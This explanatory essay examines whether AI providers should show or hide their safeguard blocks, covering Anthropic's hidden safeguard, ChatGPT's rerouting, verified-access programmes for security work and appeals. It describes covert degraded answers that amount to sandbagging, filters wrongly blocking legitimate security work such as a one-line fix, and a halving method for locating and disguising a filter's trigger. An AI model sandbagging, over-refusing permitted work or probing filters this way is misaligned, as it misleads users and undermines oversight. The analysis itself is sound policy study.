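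Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The system card's changelog lists the new description under June 11, and the passage on the safeguard no longer includes the 0.03% estimate. Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, wanted the company to drop it entirely. Anthropic has since applied a similar visible restriction to Opus 5.5.

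### The case for hiding a block

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly and expect very few false positives.

A visible block can help an attacker find what triggered it. Suppose one line in a 64-line file triggers a filter. A user who can see whether the filter fires can submit half the file, keep whichever half triggers it, and repeat. This finds the line in six tries, because 2⁶ = 64, and an attacker then knows what to disguise. To withstand this, the filter must also catch disguised versions, but broadening it will block more harmless requests.

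An attacker learns far less from each try when the filter is hidden. Suppose the hidden safeguard lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to 60%. The attacker can infer almost nothing from a single wrong answer, since the model is wrong a fifth of the time without the safeguard. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test, the attacker needs about 80 graded answers with the suspect line and 80 without it. Repeating this for each halving would take several hundred graded answers instead of six quick tries.

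Real filters are harder to search than this example suggests, because they judge a text as a whole, so there may be no single line to find. The example still supports Anthropic's claim that visible blocks make probing easier.

When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. By September 2026, it listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It gave no figures, so the rates may still be higher than the hidden version's would have been. But the improvement suggests that much of the trade-off was about how soon Anthropic could release the model, so this case doesn't show that visible filters must always make many more mistakes than hidden ones.

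### The case for showing it

The same six tries that help an attacker also help an honest programmer find that the word "unsafe" in a file triggered the block and work around it. A programmer who sees a notice can also report the mistake, wait for a better filter or use another model. If the filter is hidden, the programmer may spend days following bad advice and then blame their own work.

A narrower hidden filter makes fewer mistakes than a visible one, but each mistake can do more damage. Suppose a visible filter wrongly blocks 100 people, who each lose ten minutes, while a hidden filter wrongly weakens answers for ten people, who each lose an eight-hour working day. Users lose about 17 hours in total with the visible filter and 80 with the hidden one. Anthropic based its argument on the number of false positives, but that number alone can't show which design is better for users.

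A hidden safeguard also affects users whose answers it leaves unchanged. Once users know that a model may secretly weaken its answers on a subject, anyone working on that subject has to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Most of these suspicions would be wrong, because models make many ordinary mistakes, but users can't check individual cases.

The people best able to detect a hidden safeguard may be the ones it targets. Anthropic announced this one in a public document, so a rival AI company knew what to look for and had the resources to grade several hundred answers. A student with a legitimate question about training a small model probably could not run that test. Hiding the safeguard would therefore have given limited protection against a determined rival and left the student with no warning.

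Hiding a block could be easier to justify for a weapon that might kill thousands of people, because even a short delay for an attacker could be valuable. But Anthropic uses visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, where it describes the possible harm as catastrophic. Its only hidden safeguard was for AI development, where it said it was uncertain how severe the risks were, which makes it harder to justify the secrecy by the size of the danger.

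### ChatGPT's rerouting

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute the previous year. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said on September 2 that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those involving acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through its answer. It said it would do this whichever model the user had selected.

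Later that month, users of GPT-4o, an older model that many had chosen deliberately, reacted strongly when they noticed the switches. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system switched models for individual messages, so the next reply could come from the original model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". The Decoder reported that users had identified one of the models as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

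The second model could be more capable than the first, so this was not a fallback in the usual sense. OpenAI switched models because its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* later listed the rerouting among OpenAI's improvements. But a user who had picked GPT-4o for its manner lost that manner in the middle of a personal conversation, with no notice explaining the change.

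Telling users on request which model is active helps only those who already suspect that there is more than one. Someone who finds a reply unexpectedly cold may instead think that the chatbot has turned against them, as some people did when they were refused during mental health conversations.

A prominent notice could also hurt users. Someone who has just described feeling hopeless might take "we have moved you to a safer model" to mean they are dangerous. A small label naming the model, like the one on Claude's fallback replies, would let people find out about the switch without interrupting the conversation. There seems to be no published test of whether users in distress would notice such a label or how they would feel about it.

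### The companies' own rules

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, includes honesty among its main requirements. A passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude should not give a worse answer while implying that this is its best, which the constitution calls "deceptively sandbagging". Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should make clear that it isn't helping.

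For the user, the hidden safeguard had the same result as sandbagging. It may not have broken the rule as written, because the rule covers what Claude chooses to do, and Anthropic was changing the model from outside. Claude could have been trying its best with an altered prompt or altered internal activity. Since the rule applies to Claude and not to Anthropic, it doesn't protect people who rely on the answer from such changes.

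The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says that some kinds of instruction require "refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's rule is stricter because safe completions don't always mention what they leave out, and the rule wouldn't allow a vague overview that passes for a full attempt. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec in August 2026.

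### How much to tell the user

A company can reveal a block without revealing everything about it. Each further detail helps honest users and attackers in related ways:

| What the user learns | What an honest user can do | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Such a safeguard exists | Check important answers elsewhere | Design tests to detect it |
| It blocked this request | Rephrase, appeal or leave | See whether each attempt worked |
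| The policy area | Judge whether the filter misread the request | Work out which filter to get past |
| The exact trigger | Correct the wording at once | Disguise the wording at once |

For the hidden safeguard, Anthropic disclosed only what the first row describes, and that disclosure was easy to miss. For its visible filters, it usually tells developers which policy area a block falls under but not what triggered it. This seems a reasonable compromise. If a request to tidy up some code is blocked as "cyber", the programmer can tell that the filter made a mistake and has some idea where to look, while an attacker who asked for an exploit learns little from the same word.

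The compromise of naming only the category works less well when the category fits the question. A toxicologist who sees "bio" already knew the question was about biology, and still can't tell whether rewording it would help or whether Anthropic blocks the whole subject. Without naming the trigger, a company could say whether the block covers all requests of that kind. If it does, the toxicologist could stop rewording and apply for verified access.

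Anthropic gives much more detail about one category, requests for Claude to write out its internal reasoning. Rivals can use that reasoning to train their own models, but developers often ask for it by accident. The developer guide therefore lists typical triggers, such as a form with a field called "reasoning", and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. This advice reveals little about how to extract the reasoning, because it points people to a different request that Anthropic allows.

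A provider can also keep blocks visible but make attempts expensive. Anthropic charges developers for requests that its filters block before any output if the block is for biology, frontier AI development or attempts to extract reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because false positives are rare there.

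The charge for a short blocked request is small. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), a blocked request of 412 tokens costs about 0.4 cents, and 1,000 of them cost about $4. Attacks that need long documents would cost more, but the charge alone won't deter a well-funded group. The limit on how many requests an account can send may be a bigger obstacle, since blocked requests count towards it. Legitimate biologists whose requests Anthropic blocks on purpose also pay the charge.

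A company could also delay the notice, for example by sending users a weekly list of their weakened answers. The six-step search for a trigger would then take six weeks on one account, though an attacker with many accounts could go faster. The student would eventually learn which answers not to trust. But a week is long enough to hand in an assignment or start an expensive training run, so a delayed notice would be a poor substitute for an immediate one wherever people act quickly on the model's answers.

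## Appeals and verified access

A user who sees a block message can try to get the block lifted in four ways. Only the first can produce an immediate answer.

| Remedy | Who decides | How long it takes | What happens to the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the request in the conversation | The model, or the filter that reads the new message | Seconds | The model answers it if the explanation works |
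| Reporting a mistaken block | The company's staff | Usually no set deadline | It normally stays blocked |
| Appealing against a suspended account | The company's reviewers | Usually no set deadline | The user can send it again if the account comes back, and it may still fail |
| Applying for verified access | The company, sometimes together with a government | From a few hours to more than two weeks | The user has to send it again, with a better chance of an answer |

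An explanation costs almost nothing, but the model can't check whether it is true.

Reports of mistaken blocks mostly help later users. OpenAI asks people in its security programme to send the exact block message, the model, the time and a short description of the task without sensitive details, but it doesn't promise to answer the blocked request. Someone who can reword a request in ten seconds has little reason to send a report, so companies probably learn about only a small share of their mistakes this way.

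### Two programmes for security work

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic expanded its equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, from one level of access to three in October 2026.

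| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking code and patches | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack tests and controlled research on security weaknesses | None given |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a weakness is real | Two days |
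| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attack tests, writing exploits | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids | None set |

OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the account's owner is present. Anthropic requires individuals who want Defense Access to have a paid plan and a government photo ID, and it may also ask for a live selfie.

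Anthropic asks for much more at the higher levels. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if its business registration is at least a year old and it employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. The firm must also publish information about its testing services and supply recent proof of client work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

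Approval reduces the number of blocks but doesn't remove them all. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol unless the user has Daybreak Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, so a freelance researcher who passes every check still gets the standard blocks on those two models. Anthropic includes its Mythos models in every tier, but it forbids some activities in all of them, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Its biology safeguards also stay in place, so this programme wouldn't help the toxicologist from the previous section.

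OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict approved users to their own organisation's work, unless they get separate permission to serve customers. Approval may not take effect immediately. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an administrator or user turns them on, and on most of Anthropic's business products an administrator has to assign the access first. Until then, an approved user gets the same blocks as before and may think the company has withdrawn the approval.

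### What security researchers object to

techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how its author, a senior product engineer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in a project. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The author objected that Anthropic's programme meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data storage, with no guarantee of approval.

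Some of these objections are weaker now. Anthropic's target for Defense Access is two days, down from seven business days in early October. Organisations that already have a storage exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work, though a lone developer is unlikely to have one.

The complaint is strongest about the block on a one-line fix. Anthropic tells users that they don't need the programme to review code or patch known issues, so the block looks like a false positive by the company's own standard. If it is, verified access is a poor remedy, because an honest user has to submit a passport to get around the company's mistake.

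Other critics had already joined a programme or seen colleagues join one. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, found that the models answered inconsistently and their limits could change almost daily, even inside the programmes. He said this pushes serious researchers towards models they can download. An unnamed researcher at a smartphone component maker said that outside Anthropic's programme, the tools become nearly useless as soon as they detect security work.

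Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of CrowdFense, called the programmes infantilising. His team also searches for new weaknesses only on local models, because it fears that a discovery could leak from a company's servers or end up in training data. The team wouldn't move that work back to a hosted model even if the checks were politer or approval were automatic.

The checks can also fail without explanation. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing the identity check but repeatedly getting a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. A teammate had passed verification after a few tries on different devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals" and that they couldn't overrule or explain the result. OpenAI's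 current guidance allows another attempt if the website offers one, but support staff still can't overrule a decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days.

OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process. After correcting it, the company removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue, apologised, and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of success. A researcher who relied on the programme for their work could lose access through no fault of their own.

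### Why the companies check

The companies' main reason is that the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. In comments relayed by Begeek, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, gave the common example of asking an AI to exploit a bug, which can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. The resulting exploit would also work for a criminal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual use as the reason its general models "block most cyber work".

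An identity check gives the company information that a user can't supply by rewording the request. The company can hold a specific person responsible, and a banned user can't simply open another account under an invented name. Anthropic also stores approved users' data by default to look for misuse. These measures resemble the wider access with penalties for abuse that Thompson wanted.

However, verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal what they intend, and a criminal could steal an approved account. The risk of theft explains some requirements that applicants find excessive. An account with loosened safeguards is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so it makes sense to protect it with a physical security key, even if the owner is an expert who finds the instruction condescending.

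Anthropic considers more than an applicant's identity. It may turn down an organisation that is honest about its work because a government could force the organisation to share its access, or because the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher whom Begeek also cites, objects to large private companies deciding alone what counts as acceptable security work, and a more reliable identity check wouldn't answer that objection.

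### When waiting costs less than switching

Applying for access keeps a user only if the expected wait costs less than moving to another model. Suppose each hour of delay costs *c*, the decision takes *W* hours, the chance of approval is *p*, and switching costs *S*, which includes both the work of setting up the other model and any loss in quality. A user who waits and then gets rejected still has to switch, so waiting costs *cW* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average. Switching immediately costs *S*. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

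*cW* < *pS*.

The table applies this to two invented users, each with an 80% chance of approval. One is responding to a break-in. The other is studying old malware and has other work to do while waiting.

| | Incident responder | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $1,000 an hour | $50 a day |
| Cost of switching | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Longest wait worth accepting | 0.8 × 6,000 ÷ 1,000 = 4.8 hours | 0.8 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 16 days |
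| Delay cost of a likely wait | $48,000 for two days | $350 for a week |

The researcher should wait for a decision, but the responder should switch. Anthropic's two-day target is fast for an identity check, but it is ten times as long as the responder can wait. Approval sometimes comes sooner than that. A researcher writing for AppSecSanta (2026) was blocked in the morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon. Even a same-day answer might be too late for the responder, who couldn't know it would come so quickly.

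Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion when hosted models blocked its investigation in July. By the time OpenAI admitted it to Trusted Access, Hugging Face had already done the analysis with another model. OpenAI said the access was meant to help the company improve its defences, which could be useful in the next attack but did not help with the blocked requests. Since the intrusion, Hugging Face has changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and an application process that takes days is too slow for that kind of response.

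The responder could switch models and apply for access at the same time, which makes sense if there may be another incident. But most of the cost of switching comes from the first setup. If using the second model again costs only $500, the longest wait worth accepting falls from 4.8 hours to 24 minutes. So when a company approves a customer after an emergency, the customer may no longer need its help with blocked requests.

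The obvious solution is to apply for verified access before an incident, and Anthropic's Defense Access already covers incident response. But a team may not know it needs access, because it may never send real attack code to a model until it is under attack. Cisco Talos advises organisations to track how often models refuse their requests. That would help teams that analyse attacks regularly, but a small business might do better to test its provider with harmless samples of old malware.

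Some users stay on an older model that blocks them less often. Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. This avoids having to apply for access or switch providers, but it works only while the older model remains available and good enough.

### How often reviewers reverse a decision

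Anthropic rarely reverses account bans on appeal. Its transparency figures for the second half of 2025 show about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Users appealed about 3.6% of the bans, and 3.3% of those appeals succeeded.

These numbers leave the rate of wrongful bans very uncertain. If the reviewers were always right, at least 1,700 bans were mistakes, or about 0.1% of the total. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 47,000 bans were mistakes. The true figure could be lower than 47,000, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. It could also be higher if many honest users thought an appeal was pointless or if reviewers rejected good appeals.

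Social platforms reverse many of the moderation decisions that users challenge. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users in the EU had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024 and that the platforms had reversed around 30% of them. Independent bodies that handled users' disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed.

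Most of the platform cases concern single posts, which a reviewer can restore at little risk, but restoring an account gives its owner access to everything the model can do. The gap between 3.3% and 30% therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. People also choose which decisions to challenge, so neither percentage applies to decisions that nobody disputed.

There is no similar figure for refusals, because refused users normally have no way to appeal. A company could produce one by having reviewers examine a random sample of blocks. This would be better than counting appeals because it would include users who gave up.

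### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fair

In an online experiment about social media, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether people would accept a block more readily if they could contest it, even if they expected to lose. The experiment, reported in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, compared several appeal designs with no appeal at all. None of the designs improved people's ratings of the decision's fairness, the system's accountability and trustworthiness, or their own control.

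The text of the appeals suggests a reason. Participants disputed the decision, but also questioned whether the platform should moderate such content, whether a machine should decide, and why the system was so inconsistent. A form that can only reverse one decision doesn't address the other complaints. Thompson's objection to limits that change from day to day is similar, since winning one appeal wouldn't make the next block easier to predict.

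A later experiment gave a more favorable result. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about an automated loan decision. Being able to contest the decision made the process seem fairer, and an explanation made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

The difference may come from the setting, since people expect a bank to have a formal procedure, while many expect Facebook to do as it likes. Chatbot users might have neither expectation, so it is hard to say which result applies to them. Both experiments also measured how people felt about a decision, but someone who thinks a process is fair may still take an urgent request elsewhere.

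### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services that carry or store other people's content, gives users rights against moderation decisions. These rights are much better suited to account suspensions than to chatbot refusals.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. A service that removes a user's content or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give a clear and specific reason. It must state the facts behind the decision, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the outcome.

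Article 20 also requires services to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they can't rely on automated tools alone to decide the outcome. But this applies only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, and most small companies are exempt. Users of those platforms can also take a dispute to an independent body under Article 21, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

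A chatbot that saves conversations for its users is arguably a hosting service, at least for the saved material. If so, its maker would have to give a reason to any user whose account it suspends over what they wrote. The complaint duty in Article 20 is less likely to apply, because it covers only platforms and a private conversation doesn't reach the public. A feature that lets people publish chats or images might count as a platform, but that wouldn't automatically extend the complaint duty to private chats. Classifying a chatbot's search function as a search engine wouldn't extend it to them either.

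An ordinary refusal probably falls outside both articles. Article 17 concerns restrictions on what the user supplied, but in a refusal the user's prompt stays in place and the model doesn't produce new text. A lawyer could argue that a filter's block partially suspends the service because of the user's text, and Article 17 does mention partial suspension. That reading would stretch the law a long way, since every block by the filter would require a formal statement of reasons.

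### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured how an appeal route affects whether users of an AI system retry, attempt a jailbreak or switch to another system. A user with a realistic route to approval might apply instead of continuing to reword the request. But a user who goes through an identity check and gets an unexplained rejection might feel more justified in trying a jailbreak than someone who never had the option to apply.

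A little evidence suggests that verified access affects which company people pay. The researcher on OpenAI's forum whose application kept failing already had Anthropic's approval, and said that lack of access was the only thing preventing them from switching to OpenAI's programming tool and a more expensive plan.

To test how offering verified access affects what blocked users do, a company could include a link to its verification programme in a random half of its cybersecurity block messages and compare what the two groups do next. To test the effect of approval, it could compare applicants whose reviews happened to finish early with similar applicants still in the queue. Anthropic may already have the data for this second test, since it says high demand has pushed its reviews for Red Team Access beyond two weeks. Anthropic could see from its logs who stopped using Claude during the wait,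 but it would have to ask those people whether they had moved to another model.
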